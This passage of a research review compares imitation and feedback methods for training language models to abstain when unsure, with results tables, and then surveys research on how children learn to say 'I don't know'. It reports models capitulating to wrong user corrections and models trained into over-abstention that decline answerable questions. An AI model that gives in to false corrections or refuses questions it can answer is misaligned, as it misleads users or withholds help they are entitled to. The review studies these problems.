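The same training method can have different effects in different model families. In the Tülu 3 family, the model gave in to users most after supervised fine-tuning, and DPO then made it give in less. In the OLMo 2 family, the model gave in more after every training stage. Preference feedback may well teach some models to agree with users, but imitation through supervised fine-tuning had already done so in both families.

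Naming another answer had a much stronger effect. When the user replied "I think the answer is B", with B a wrong option, post-trained models switched to it in 61% to 100% of cases. Most switched nearly as often from firmly held answers as from doubtful ones. Qwen2.5 7B was an exception, switching on only about a quarter of its most firmly held answers. Yao and colleagues read the answer from a single token, so the models could not reason first. Lee's results suggest that longer replies could change these rates.

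### When the user is wrong

A specific correction is the most useful kind when the user is right and the most harmful when the user is wrong. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) points out that a user who doubts a correct answer is the person least able to notice that the model was wrong to retract it.

How a model should respond depends on how likely it was to be right before the objection. Suppose users object to 10% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. If an answer had a 90% chance of being right, its chance after an objection is

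0.9 × 0.1 / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.6.

If the answer had only a 40% chance of being right, the same calculation gives 10%. The model should probably keep the first answer but state less confidence, and drop the second. With a threshold of τ = 0.75, it should abstain in both cases, even though the first answer is more likely right than wrong. In most of the models that Yao and colleagues tested, however, initial certainty hardly affected whether the model switched when the user named an alternative.

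Training on such conversations could make this worse. If a model accepts a false correction, Kleine Buening and colleagues' method will lower the probability of the right answer it gave before. In their experiments with simulated users, models adapted quickly. After 50 exchanges with a user who wanted short, casual answers, the trained model's responses beat the original's more than 85% of the time. Adapting this quickly is useful for style, which is up to the user, but not for facts. The researchers acknowledge that the method can't by itself distinguish good-faith feedback from attempts to manipulate the model.

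A developer could check each correction against a reference answer before training on it. That would remove many false corrections, but the method would then need the same answer key that a correctness reward needs, and it would work only on questions that have a reference answer.

### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have trained a model to abstain through interactive correction and compared the result with training on scores alone. Terven and colleagues study only training on scores. Their reinforcement learning brought no consistent gains for Qwen3-14B. A separate component that selects which answers to release raised average coverage on TriviaQA from 20.2% to 30.9%, while the error rate among released answers fell from 23.0% to 14.5%.

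A fair comparison would give two copies of a model the same questions and score each copy's own answers by the same rule, but only one copy would also get an explanation of each mistake. Useful explanations would be hard to write, because a teacher can tell from one answer that 1791 is the wrong year for Haydn's death, but not whether the model had a good chance of getting the year right. The teacher would have to sample the model's answers repeatedly before truthfully saying "you had no basis for that", as trainers already do when they label data for supervised fine-tuning.

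The closest existing work is *Found in Conversation* by Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), which trains models to wait when a user reveals a maths problem piece by piece. Supervised fine-tuning first teaches the model to defer or ask for the missing details, with varied wording so that it doesn't just memorize a phrase. The model then often defers even when it has everything it needs.

In the next stage, the model writes its own replies throughout the conversation. A frozen copy of the model receives the whole problem at once, and training pushes the model's final answer in the conversation toward the copy's answer. Across five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, accuracy in conversation reached 92% to 100% of what the original models achieved when given the whole problem at once.

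This is encouraging evidence that on-policy training can correct over-abstention caused by imitation. But Chen and colleagues' models only had to notice details missing from the conversation. That training would not teach them to recognize whether they know a fact, such as when Haydn died.

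## Direct comparisons of imitation and feedback

No study has yet compared interactive correction directly with the other two methods, but several have trained the same model to abstain by imitation and by feedback. These studies count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, whereas Yaldiz and colleagues and Xie and colleagues compared imitation and feedback on calibration. None of the abstention studies changes only the training method, so what each one shows depends on what else differed.

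### An early comparison

Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, worked with Llama 2 7B Chat, a small model from 2023. They sampled ten answers to each TriviaQA question and counted the question as known only if all ten were right. The training target was one of the model's own right answers for a known question, and a fixed sentence saying the question was beyond the model's knowledge for any other.

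Supervised fine-tuning used all of the roughly 79,000 training questions. The feedback methods began with supervised fine-tuning on half of them. The researchers collected the fine-tuned model's answers to the other half and built preference pairs that ranked a right answer above "I don't know" on known questions, and "I don't know" above a wrong answer on unknown ones. They used these pairs for DPO and to train a reward model, which they used for PPO and, in a third method, to choose the best of ten sampled answers. The preferences came from the same ten-sample check as the supervised labels, not from people comparing answers.

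The researchers counted a response as truthful if it was right or if it declined an unknown question:

| Method | TriviaQA: right | TriviaQA: unknown and declined | TriviaQA: truthful | Natural Questions: truthful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that allows "I don't know" | 37.4% | 29.6% | 66.9% | 61.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 28.6% | 46.2% | 74.8% | 69.9% |
| DPO | 39.3% | 38.6% | 77.9% | 66.5% |
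| PPO | 35.9% | 40.6% | 76.5% | 65.2% |
| Best of ten | 38.4% | 40.6% | 79.0% | 68.0% |

Supervised fine-tuning made the model abstain far too often. It declined 43% of the TriviaQA questions it had originally answered correctly ten times out of ten. (Zhu and colleagues cite this experiment as a fall in accuracy from 45.05% to 28.57%, but 45.05% is the share of test questions labelled known.) The feedback methods gave many more correct answers and performed better on TriviaQA.

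Supervised fine-tuning beat all three feedback methods on Natural Questions, which none of the models had trained on. DPO gave five more right answers per hundred questions than supervised fine-tuning, but eight fewer correct abstentions. Feedback had probably made the model more willing to answer without making it much better at choosing when. By the ten-out-of-ten standard, the model knew 45% of the TriviaQA test questions but only 25% of Natural Questions, so extra willingness to answer helped on TriviaQA and hurt on Natural Questions. The best result on Natural Questions, 72.3%, came from another form of imitation. The model learned from labels for many cut-offs at once, and a number in the prompt set how cautious it should be.

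Some details of the set-up mattered more than the choice between imitation and feedback. With DPO alone, the model was truthful on only 66.1% of TriviaQA questions, partly because it sometimes garbled the fixed sentence used in scoring. Adding the imitation loss with a weight of 0.01 raised this to 77.9%. When Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama model on labels of what two other models knew, Mistral 7B and Baichuan 2 7B, it scored 69.0% and 61.9%, against 74.8% with its own labels. The other models' label sets also contained more "I don't know" examples, which may have contributed to the gap. Still, using another model's labels lowered the score by 6 to 13 points, while the feedback methods beat supervised fine-tuning by only 2 to 4 points.

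### A three-outcome reward against R-Tuning

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) score a right answer +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the probability of being right is above 0.5. They trained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions with accompanying web pages, and tested them on CRAG and three other datasets. The prompt offered "I don't know" as an answer, and the untrained models already used it about 15% of the time. Reinforcement learning therefore had abstentions to reward from the start, unlike in Jha and colleagues' maths experiments.

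These are the average percentages of questions answered right, answered wrong and declined when the models had no documents and had to rely on memory:

| Training | Qwen2.5 7B: right / wrong / declined | Llama 3.1 8B: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7 / 61.4 / 15.9 | 32.1 / 53.1 / 14.8 |
| Supervised, on reference answers | 21.3 / 78.7 / 0 | 24.8 / 75.2 / 0 |
| Supervised, on the model's own selected reasoning | 23.8 / 48.4 / 27.8 | 31.7 / 56.8 / 11.5 |
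| R-Tuning | 9.8 / 11.3 / 78.9 | 19.9 / 33.5 / 46.6 |
| Correctness reward | 28.6 / 70.6 / 0.8 | 36.7 / 63.3 / 0 |
| Three-outcome reward | 18.6 / 12.9 / 68.5 | 31.0 / 20.5 / 48.5 |

Imitation and feedback both almost eliminated abstention when training gave no credit for it. Imitating reference answers also made both models less accurate than before training, as one would expect from Schulman's argument. But some of that loss may be because the reference answers lacked the reasoning that the untrained models wrote before answering.

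The Llama column has the best evidence for feedback. R-Tuning and the three-outcome reward led to about the same number of abstentions, but the model trained with the reward gave 11 more right answers per hundred questions and 13 fewer wrong ones. It must have been better at choosing which questions to answer, better at answering them, or both. The choice is less clear on Qwen, because R-Tuning produced slightly fewer errors but only about half as many right answers. At τ = 0.75, both methods would score worse on both models than abstaining on every question.

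R-Tuning was at a disadvantage, though. The main measure was right answers minus wrong ones, which is exactly what the three-outcome reward pays for. The R-Tuning labels followed a different standard, treating a question as unknown only if all 256 sampled answers were wrong. A question that the model got right once in 256 attempts therefore had an answer as its training target, though the reward would favor declining it. A cut-off of one half would have made R-Tuning a fairer opponent. (It might not have helped on Qwen, where R-Tuning already led to too much abstention.)

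Wei and colleagues also varied how closely the training followed the model's current behavior, this time giving Llama documents to read. They scored each model by the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. After one round of DPO, the score was −10.1. Rebuilding the pairs from the latest model's answers raised the score to 12.6 after three rounds, but it fell to −2.0 after a fourth. GRPO, which generates new answers throughout training, reached 25.6. This fits the idea that on-policy training helps, although switching from DPO to GRPO also changed the algorithm.

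These results could disappear with a different grader. With another language model as the grader, Llama got 56.6% of the CRAG questions right and 19.4% wrong. With string matching, it got none right and 3.6% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. An RL result can therefore depend more on the grader than on the learning method.

### Comparisons on questions nobody can answer

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the three-outcome reward but pushes the model harder to abstain on questions where its attempts mostly fail. It adds 1 − 2p̂ to each abstention's usual advantage, where p̂ is the share of attempted answers that were right. If the model tries the Haydn question eight times and produces two right answers, five wrong ones and one "I don't know", p̂ is 2/7, and the abstention's advantage rises from about 0.44 to 0.87.

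They trained on 656 CRAG questions and tested on AbstentionBench, where many of the questions lack an answer for anyone. Their main measure was F1, which combines the share of abstentions that were warranted with the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined. These are the scores for one dataset from each category:

| Category | Llama 3.1 8B: R-Tuning | Llama 3.1 8B: TIAR | Qwen3-8B: R-Tuning | Qwen3-8B: TIAR |
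|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | 91.7 | 97.9 | 82.1 | 79.3 |
| Unclear intent | 82.4 | 84.6 | 91.2 | 91.2 |
| Out-of-date knowledge | 69.9 | 74.5 | 81.2 | 80.4 |
| Missing context | 75.3 | 77.6 | 92.4 | 94.0 |
| False premise | 56.0 | 58.2 | 79.9 | 79.7 |
| Subjective question | 75.0 | 76.2 | 87.0 | 87.2 |

TIAR scored higher than R-Tuning in every category on Llama, but the two scored about the same on Qwen3. Even on Llama, supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct responses matched or beat TIAR in three categories. The paper reports that TIAR scored best in five of six categories, which is true only if a tie or a win on just one of the two models counts.

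Pan and colleagues used the same starting models and questions for every method, but ran each method only once. Some of the differences are tiny. The "answer unknown" set seems to contain only 23 unanswerable questions, and R-Tuning's lead there on Qwen3 is a difference of two needless abstentions. TIAR beat the plain three-outcome reward on only 17 of 31 datasets. Qwen3 had also already been through reinforcement learning, so its R-Tuning scores show what imitation adds to a model already trained with feedback.

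In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) matched the training for imitation and feedback more closely. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5 3B on 4,600 examples written by DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, and then trained it with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. On answerable questions, a right answer earned 1 point and "I don't know" lost 1. On unanswerable ones, "I don't know" earned 0.3, with another 0.7 for correctly explaining what was missing. They trained another version by imitation alone, using DeepSeek-V3's responses to the questions from the reinforcement learning stage and the same number of iterations.

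| Training | Answerable: right | Answerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% |
| None, but five examples in the prompt | 50.4% | 23.2% | 59.2% |
| First supervised stage only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% |
| Imitation throughout | 47.1% | 24.1% | 78.4% |
| Supervised start, then GRPO | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |
| The same, with no penalty for needless abstention | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% |

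Liang and colleagues prefer the GRPO model because it kept its accuracy on answerable questions, but the model trained by imitation correctly abstained on more of the unanswerable ones. When right answers and correct abstentions count equally, both models average about 63%, so the preference depends on which mistakes matter more.

The penalty for needless abstention made a larger difference than the choice between imitation and feedback. When trained without the penalty, the GRPO model was more cautious than the imitation model and declined over a third of the answerable questions. The choice of training questions also mattered. A model trained without unanswerable questions got 67.5% of answerable questions right but declined only 4.4% of unanswerable ones. With five examples in the prompt, only one of them unanswerable, the untrained model declined more unanswerable questions than it did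 after the first supervised stage.

### Changing the model or filtering its answers

Terven and colleagues asked whether to train the model to abstain or leave it alone and train something else to filter its answers. They started from Qwen3-14B and used no supervised examples of abstention before reinforcement learning. Each prompt stated a threshold τ, and the model had to answer or write "IDK". They tested four variants:

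- A compared responses in groups of four and used one threshold for each question.
- B compared them in groups of eight, again with one threshold for each question.
- C also used groups of eight, but trained on each question at three thresholds.
- D was like C, except that the reward always used τ = 0.75, whatever the prompt stated.

The alternative was an answer selector, a copy of the model with a small set of extra weights trained to estimate the probability that a proposed answer is right. The selector gives the answer if this probability is above a threshold, τ. A simpler filter asks the original model whether its answer is true and turns the response into a calibrated probability.

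The test used thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, neither of which appeared in the reinforcement learning. The scores below follow the threshold rule, per hundred questions, and average the two thresholds:

| Method | TriviaQA: score | TriviaQA: answered | TriviaQA: errors among answers | NQ-Open: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | −14.1 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −27.9 |
| Variant A | −0.9 | 27.5% | 28.7% | −3.8 |
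| Variant B | −0.1 | 31.0% | 25.7% | −3.6 |
| Variant C | +0.9 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −2.3 |
| Variant D | −2.7 | 46.3% | 31.0% | −7.7 |
| Simple calibrated filter | +2.4 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −3.1 |
| Trained selector | +4.2 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −1.2 |
| Never answering | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

After reinforcement learning, all four variants scored 11 to 15 points higher on TriviaQA than the original model, but it is unclear which variant is best. The largest difference was between C and D. C averaged 3.6 points higher, but the 99% interval ran from −2.2 to 8.4, and D scored higher in one of the three training runs. The simple filter, which didn't change the model, had a higher average score than any of the four variants.

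The selector beat the simple filter by 1.8 points (99% interval 1.0 to 2.6), with a gain in every run. Its gain in coverage is an average of very different results at two thresholds. At τ = 0.65, both methods answered about 40% of the questions, and the selector cut errors among those answers from 23.0% to 16.2%. At τ = 0.85, the simple filter released only two of 2,000 answers, while the selector answered 20.9% of the questions. The result at 0.65 is better evidence that the selector could tell right answers from wrong ones, because the two methods gave nearly the same number of answers.

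The comparison between the selector and the filter is fair because both judged the same answers. The comparison between the selector and reinforcement learning is much less fair. The selector trained on 2,000 questions and the reinforcement learning runs on 504, after Terven and colleagues halved the number to save time. The selector also had a separate calibration stage and needed an extra scoring step for every answer, but a selector run took about 40 minutes and a reinforcement learning run about two hours. For someone with one machine and little time, the selector looks like the better choice, though the experiment can't show what longer reinforcement learning would achieve.

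The selector was trained with supervised learning, but on grades of the model's own answers rather than on answers from another source. Its success therefore isn't evidence for imitation either.

Results on NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions, show that none of these methods is close to working reliably on new data. The selector had the highest average score of the methods that answered questions, but it still scored below never answering. At τ = 0.85, a third of its released answers were graded as wrong, and any error rate above 15% makes the score negative. The selector was calibrated on TriviaQA, and that calibration evidently didn't carry over well. Grading errors explain part of the shortfall. Correcting the labels in a reviewed sample raised the score to −0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

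### More abstention or better abstention?

If training only makes a model more cautious, it will decline more questions it can't answer, but also more that it can. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) looked for this pattern in *DECLINECRAFT*, using questions about the video game Minecraft. The game's wiki contained the answers to 700 of the questions by the end of March 2025. Another 300 questions were about features added later. Each model could use its own knowledge and five passages from the March 2025 version of the wiki.

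To abstain correctly, a model had to admit that it didn't know. When asked about copper horse armor, a later addition, Qwen3 32B replied that no such item existed. The researchers didn't count this as abstaining, because neither the old wiki nor the model's memory could justify the claim.

They tested three models that other researchers had trained to abstain. Two were versions of Trust-Align, which learned from preference pairs to answer only from supplied documents. The smaller one, built on Qwen2.5 3B, correctly declined 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% before that training. But it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones, and its accuracy over all answerable questions fell from 49.1% to 22.7%. It correctly answered 52.2% of those it attempted, compared with 50.3% for the original model, so it had become much more cautious but only slightly better at choosing which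 ones to answer. The 7-billion-parameter version changed in much the same way.

The third was Liang and colleagues' GRPO model, also built on Qwen2.5 3B. It declined 87.7% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 73.1% of the answerable ones. Much of this behavior came from its prompt, since the original model declined 75.7% and attempted 75.9% with the same prompt. Training increased correct abstention by 12 points and reduced attempted answers by about 3 points, which is a good tradeoff.

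Thakur and colleagues conclude that training to abstain moves models along the trade-off between answering and abstaining but doesn't improve the trade-off itself. They compared the three models with 27 others, and none of the three clearly did better than the best combinations of answering and abstention rates in that group. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, also declined 87.7% of the unanswerable questions while attempting 78.7% of the answerable ones.

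That is a demanding standard for a model with 3 billion parameters, since most of the others were far larger. A small model can improve on its own starting point without beating the best large ones. But the result is evidence against treating a high abstention rate as proof that a method works. It also can't show which approach is better, because Trust-Align and the GRPO model had different training data and neither had trained for this task.

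### What deployed models do

These experiments used small open models, most of them at least a year old. For commercial models, there are test results but no controlled comparisons. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, has a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. Among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, the firm measures how often it gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining. It calls this share the hallucination rate:

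wrong answers / (wrong answers + abstentions).

On the earlier SimpleQA figures, o4-mini would have a rate of 75/76, or 99%, and GPT-5-mini 26/78, or 33%.

A model with a lower rate can still give users more wrong answers. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, answers 10 wrongly and declines 10. Its rate is 10 out of 20, or 50%. Another answers 20 correctly, answers 16 wrongly and declines 64, so its rate is 16 out of 80, or only 20%. The measure also misses over-abstention, since a model that always declined would have a rate of zero.

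Even so, the gap between o4-mini and GPT-5-mini is too wide to dismiss, especially as the two models were about equally accurate. Outsiders can't tell which training produced it, because the laboratories don't publish their full training recipes and most chatbots are trained with both imitation and feedback. GPT-5-mini might abstain more because of its supervised examples, a larger penalty for wrong answers, more unanswerable questions in training, or an instruction added after training. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, changing one penalty raised needless abstentions from 20% to 36% without changing the method, so two laboratories could use the same methods in the same order and still produce models that abstain at very different rates.

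A laboratory could narrow this down by publishing its model's hallucination rate and accuracy after each training stage. Outsiders can already measure both for Tülu 3.

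## How children learn to say they do not know

Young children often answer questions when they don't know the answer, even if the question makes no sense. By the age of two, many can signal that they don't know something, but they take years to do so reliably when an adult asks.

Children get little practice in everyday life at saying they do not know. Brubacher, Poole and Dickinson (2015) point out in *The use of ground rules in investigative interviews with children* that adults tend to ask children questions they already know the answer to, such as "What kind of animal is this?" Children learn that adults expect a reply. Much of the research comes from investigative interviews, in which police officers or social workers ask a child about a suspected crime. The child may be the only person who knows what happened, and a guess can do serious harm.

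### Confabulating, lying, guessing and giving in

Suppose an adult has put a toy in a box without letting a child see which toy it was, and the child says that it is a lion. This could happen for several reasons:

- A child who is lying believes that it is some other toy and wants to mislead the adult.
- A child who is guessing knows that they don't know, but picks a likely answer anyway.
- A suggestible child takes the answer from someone else, perhaps because the adult asked, "Is it the lion?" Some children come to believe the suggestion, while others only go along with it.
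- A child who is confabulating comes up with the lion without help and believes that they know.

A child's answer alone doesn't show whether the child really knows or is just guessing, so researchers have to ask further questions. Many studies count any answer to an unanswerable question as an error, so a high error rate is weak evidence of confabulation.

### Signs of uncertainty in toddlers

Children can act on their uncertainty before they can describe it. Goupil, Romand-Monnier and Kouider (2016), in *Infants ask for help when they know they don't know*, tested 80 infants aged 20 months. An adult hid a toy under one of two boxes, and the infant pointed to a box after a delay of 3 to 12 seconds. On some trials, a curtain kept the infant from seeing where the adult hid the toy. Half of the infants had learned beforehand that they could ask a parent for help instead of pointing. The parents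 of the other half didn't respond.

When infants in the first group, who could ask for help, pointed to a box, they chose the right one 66% of the time, compared with 56% in the second group and the 50% expected from guessing. The 21 infants who asked for help at least once in each condition asked more often after longer delays and when they had not seen the hiding. But 14 of the 40 infants in the first group never asked for help, and they were no more accurate than the second group.

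The first group made fewer errors than the second but pointed to the right box about as often. That rate looks slightly too high, because an infant who has forgotten where the toy is will guess right half the time, so asking for help should prevent some right answers as well as some wrong ones. Each infant had at most two trials at each level of difficulty, so the experiment could easily have missed a small drop in right answers.

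The infants also needed to learn that asking was an option. Those in the second group sometimes turned to their parents, but no more often on hard trials than on easy ones. At home, however, *Growing Communicators* found that toddlers sought information or help from caregivers about five times an hour, in just over 8% of the interactions recorded.

Children start to say that they don't know something at about the same age as they start to show it with gestures. *Gestural and Prosodic Development Act as Sister Systems* describes a study of 64 American children, recorded every four months from 14 to 42 months of age. By 22 months, a fifth of them had turned up their palms to show that they didn't know something, and by 42 months almost half had. They began to say things like "I don't know" between 22 and 26 months, and such statements then quickly became more common.

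*'I Don't Know'* (Harris, Yang and Cui, 2017) examined the everyday speech of two English-speaking children and one Mandarin-speaking child up to the age of three. The children used "know" and "not know" to claim knowledge, deny it or ask about it, usually in relation to the current topic of conversation. They rarely mentioned what a third person knew. Harris and colleagues conclude that two-year-olds already have a concept of knowledge that helps them exchange information. Three children are too few to establish when this concept typically develops, and a child may say "I don't know" just to end a conversation.

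Helming, O'Madagain and Tomasello (2024) caution that studies have shown that toddlers can recognize when they lack information, but have not shown that they can form a belief and then consider that it might be wrong. Noticing that no answer comes to mind is probably easier than doubting an answer that does.

### Claiming to know after seeing part of the evidence

*Escape From Metaignorance* (Rohwer, Kloo and Perner, 2012) found a large difference of this kind in 92 Austrian children aged 2 to 7. In one task, an experimenter hid a toy in a box without showing the child any toys. In another, the child first saw and named two toys, and the experimenter then secretly put one in the box. In a third, the child saw the toy inside the box. The experimenter then asked, "Do you know now which toy is inside or do you not know?"

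A child who claimed to know without having seen the toy in the box was then asked to name it and say whether they really knew or were just guessing. Admitting to a guess at this point counted as a correct response. The table shows the percentage of correct responses:

| Age | Saw no toys | Saw two toys, one of which was then hidden | Saw the toy in the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 97 | 22 | 88 |
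| 4 | 84 | 31 | 97 |
| 5 | 80 | 35 | 100 |
| 6 | 95 | 93 | 100 |
| 7 | 100 | 95 | 100 |

Even the youngest children nearly always said they did not know when they had no idea what the toy could be. But once they had seen two toys that might be in the box, most children under 6 claimed to know which one was inside.

Of the 45 children under 6 who claimed to know and were then asked about guessing, only five ever admitted guessing. This comes close to confabulation. The children were probably not just trying to look clever, since they could also have claimed to know when they had seen no toys, and they rarely did.

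The jump at age 6 is less sudden than it looks in the table. Of the 40 children aged 6 and 7, 23 also claimed to know at least once, but 21 of them then admitted to guessing. So part of the improvement was that older children were more willing to take back a hasty claim. Only three children backed down when they had really seen the toy in the box, so the question about guessing didn't simply pressure them into it.

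Rohwer and colleagues considered two explanations for the younger children's mistake. Children might notice that a guess between two toys is fairly likely to be right and treat that as knowledge. Or they might think they know whenever a plausible answer comes to mind easily. To compare these explanations, the researchers ran a second experiment with 101 children aged 3 to 7, showing them 2, 3, 5 or 10 toys before hiding one. With ten toys, a guess would be wrong 90% of the time, but children were not significantly more likely to admit ignorance than with two.

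This favors the second explanation. So does an earlier experiment, described by Rohwer and colleagues, in which 5-year-olds rated their certainty on a scale instead of putting it into words. When the children had seen two balls of different colors but not where each one went, their average certainty about the color of a hidden ball was about 80%. For the names of unfamiliar objects, it was below 20%. They could express uncertainty when they had no answer, but were overconfident when an answer came easily. Rohwer and colleagues acknowledge that their own questions may have been too crude to detect smaller differences in how uncertain children felt.

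Younger children are better at recognizing their own ignorance when they have a reason to care whether they know. In *Young Children's Sensitivity to Their Own Ignorance in Informing Others* (2016), Kim, Paulus and colleagues let 3- and 4-year-olds decide whether to tell another person what was in a box. The children tended to judge their ignorance accurately when making this decision, but overestimated their knowledge when an experimenter asked about it directly.

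Meyer, Proft and colleagues (2026), in *Three-year-old Children Make Explicit Metacognitive Judgments*, went further by having a partner who needed the answer ask the child directly. An experimenter hid one of three toy animals and left. The partner, who would win a sticker for naming the right animal, then asked the child, "Do you know which animal it is?" In a control experiment, the experimenter who had hidden the toy asked the question instead. Three-year-olds admitted that they didn't know in these shares of trials:

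| Experiment | Who asked | Admitted not knowing |
|---|---|---|
| Blurry window in the box | Partner who needed the answer | 81% |
| No window on the child's side | Partner who needed the answer | 63% |
| No window on the child's side | Experimenter who had hidden the toy | 45% |

When the children could see the animal clearly, they said they didn't know in at most 5% of trials. All three results in the table are well above the 22% that Rohwer and colleagues found at this age. The gap between the last two rows was not statistically significant, although Meyer and colleagues had expected the partner to make the difference.

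Another possible reason is that in the experiments with a partner, children learned during a warm-up that it was acceptable not to know. Meyer and colleagues also suggest that the box helped, because one side had a clear window, which made the contrast between knowing and not knowing obvious. Whatever the reason, failure on the older task doesn't show that 3-year-olds can't recognize partial ignorance. Age may not be the main obstacle, since 5-year-olds admitted ignorance in only 61% of trials in the experiment with the blurry window.

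### Questions that invite an answer

Whether a child admits to not knowing can depend as much on the wording of the question as on what the child knows. In 1980, Hughes and Grieve reported that children tried to answer nonsensical questions instead of asking what they meant. Waterman, Blades and Spencer (2000), in *Do children try to answer nonsensical questions?*, asked children aged 5 to 8 sensible and nonsensical questions, half of which called for a yes or no. The children tried to answer three quarters of the nonsensical yes/no questions, such as "Is a box louder than a knee?", but only a small proportion of the nonsensical open questions, such as "Where do circles live?"

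When asked whether a jumper was angrier than a tree, most children chose the jumper, as Waterman (2024) recalls in *From the archive*. Three weeks later, the same children judged almost perfectly which questions were silly. Many of them had probably recognized the nonsense but answered anyway, so their answers are poor evidence of confabulation.

Nonsensical questions are rare in real interviews, but children also often say yes or no to sensible questions that they can't answer. In *Interviewing children and adults* (Waterman, Blades and Spencer, 2001), 128 children aged 5 to 9 and 23 adults heard two short stories and answered questions about them. Half of the questions had no answer in the stories. When an unanswerable question began with a word such as "what" or "where", most children and adults correctly said that they didn't know. When it called for a yes or no, most children and just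 over a fifth of the adults gave one. Both groups answered almost all of the answerable questions correctly, so poor memory for the stories can't explain the difference.

There are two plausible explanations. One is that a yes/no question supplies the possible answers, so a child can pick one without searching their memory. Brubacher and colleagues compare this to Rohwer and colleagues' task, where seeing two toys gave children an easy answer. The other is that children tend to defer to adults and may feel uncomfortable failing to answer them, as *Children's requests for clarification in investigative interviews about suspected sexual abuse* (2015) notes.

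Both explanations have some support. In *Indicating when you do not know the answer*, Waterman, Blades and Spencer (2004) staged an event for 149 children aged 5 to 9, with the interviewer either present or absent. The children were more likely to say "don't know" to unanswerable questions if the interviewer had missed the event. The questions and the children's memories were no different, which suggests that children's answers are affected by what they think the adult expects. But the children also found unanswerable yes/no questions harder than open ones.

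Interviewers often ask young children yes/no questions even when mistakes could have serious consequences. *Young children's response tendencies toward yes-no questions concerning actions* (Fritzley, Lindsay and Lee, 2013) cites a review in which 64% of child protection workers' questions to young children were yes/no questions. In a separate study of police interviews, about 40% of the questions to children aged 4 to 7 offered only a limited choice of answers.

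### Telling children the rule and practising it

Many interviewers begin with ground rules, such as telling the child to say "I don't know" instead of guessing. Brubacher and colleagues reviewed 15 experiments in which only some of the children received this rule.

In two experiments with children no older than 5, merely telling them that they could say "I don't know" had no effect. In another, it led children aged 6, 8 and 10 to say it more often, but didn't make them more accurate.

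A good explanation can work without practice. Nesbitt and Markham (1999) had children aged 3 to 5 watch a fox puppet for 20 minutes in situations where he should say "I don't know". The children later said it more often and got more questions right overall. Endres, Poggenpohl and Erben (1999) used a much shorter explanation. They told children to say "I don't know" if someone asked how old the grandmother in the story was, because the story didn't mention her age. This also worked well, perhaps because it gave both an example and a reason.

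Four of the five published studies that included practice found that instruction helped. In the fifth, one adult taught the rules and another conducted the interview, which may have made children less likely to apply them. But comparing these studies with those that had no practice doesn't show how much practice adds. The practice studies also usually left more time between the event and the interview, and they all used live events, whereas some of the others used videos or stories.

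In *The Effects of Practice on Children's Ability to Apply Ground Rules*, Danby, Brubacher and colleagues (2015) gave 260 children aged 5 to 9 three rules: say "I don't know" when you don't know, say "I don't understand" when you don't understand, and correct the interviewer when they are wrong. Half of the children also practised the rules. Practice helped them say "I don't know" when they should, but for the other two rules it was no better than just hearing the rule. The children had answered the practice questions for those two rules accurately, so knowing a rule wasn't enough to make them use it later.

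Children seem to need longer training to say "I don't understand" than to say "I don't know". In one experiment that Brubacher and colleagues describe, preschoolers and older children had three sessions on how to spot a confusing question and ask for a clearer one. Afterwards, 91% asked the interviewer to rephrase at least one difficult question, compared with 52% of children without the training. The difference between the two phrases matters to an interviewer because a child who says "I don't know" when a word is unfamiliar may still know the answer.

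Few interviewers have time for three training sessions. *Children's Performance On Ground Rules Questions* (Dickinson, Brubacher and Poole, 2015) reports that ordinary ground rules usually take only two to four minutes. A more recent review, *Research on the use of ground rules in interviews with children* (Brubacher and Brown, 2026), still stresses practice but notes its limits with younger children and places more importance on asking the right questions in the rest of the interview.

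### Saying "I don't know" too often

Training can also lead children to say "I don't know" to questions they could have answered, as happened in two well-known programs that Brubacher and colleagues describe.

Gee, Gregory and Pipe (1999) gave children aged 9 to 13 practice questions such as "Is my middle name Barbara or Jane?" and "What color is your pet dinosaur?" They praised the children for saying "I don't know" and told them they could correct the interviewer. In the interview that followed, the trained children gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. The 7-year-olds in Saywitz and Moan-Hardie (1994) said "I don't know" more often after training and also gave fewer correct answers.

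Both teams then changed the training to encourage children to answer when they did know. In the second experiment by Gee and colleagues, with children aged 9 to 11, the trainers also praised correct answers to ordinary questions. Errors fell again, this time without a loss of correct answers. This suggests that the first version had taught the children to say "I don't know" more often, but that they still needed practice at judging when to say it.

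Waterman and Blades (2011), in *Helping children correctly say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions*, interviewed 6- and 8-year-olds about an event in their classroom. Simple instructions before the interview led the 6-year-olds, but not the 8-year-olds, to say "I don't know" to more of the unanswerable questions, without reducing their correct answers to the others. In a second experiment, letting children first describe the event in their own words increased appropriate "I don't know" responses to yes/no questions and helped the younger children answer more of the answerable questions correctly. Describing the event first may have helped them tell what they remembered.

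Explaining to children why it is acceptable not to know also helps. Mulder and Vrij (1996) told some children aged 4 to 10 that they could say "I don't know", others that the interviewer hadn't been at the event, and a third group both. The children who heard both used "I don't know" more selectively than those who heard only one.

### Rewards, feedback and experience

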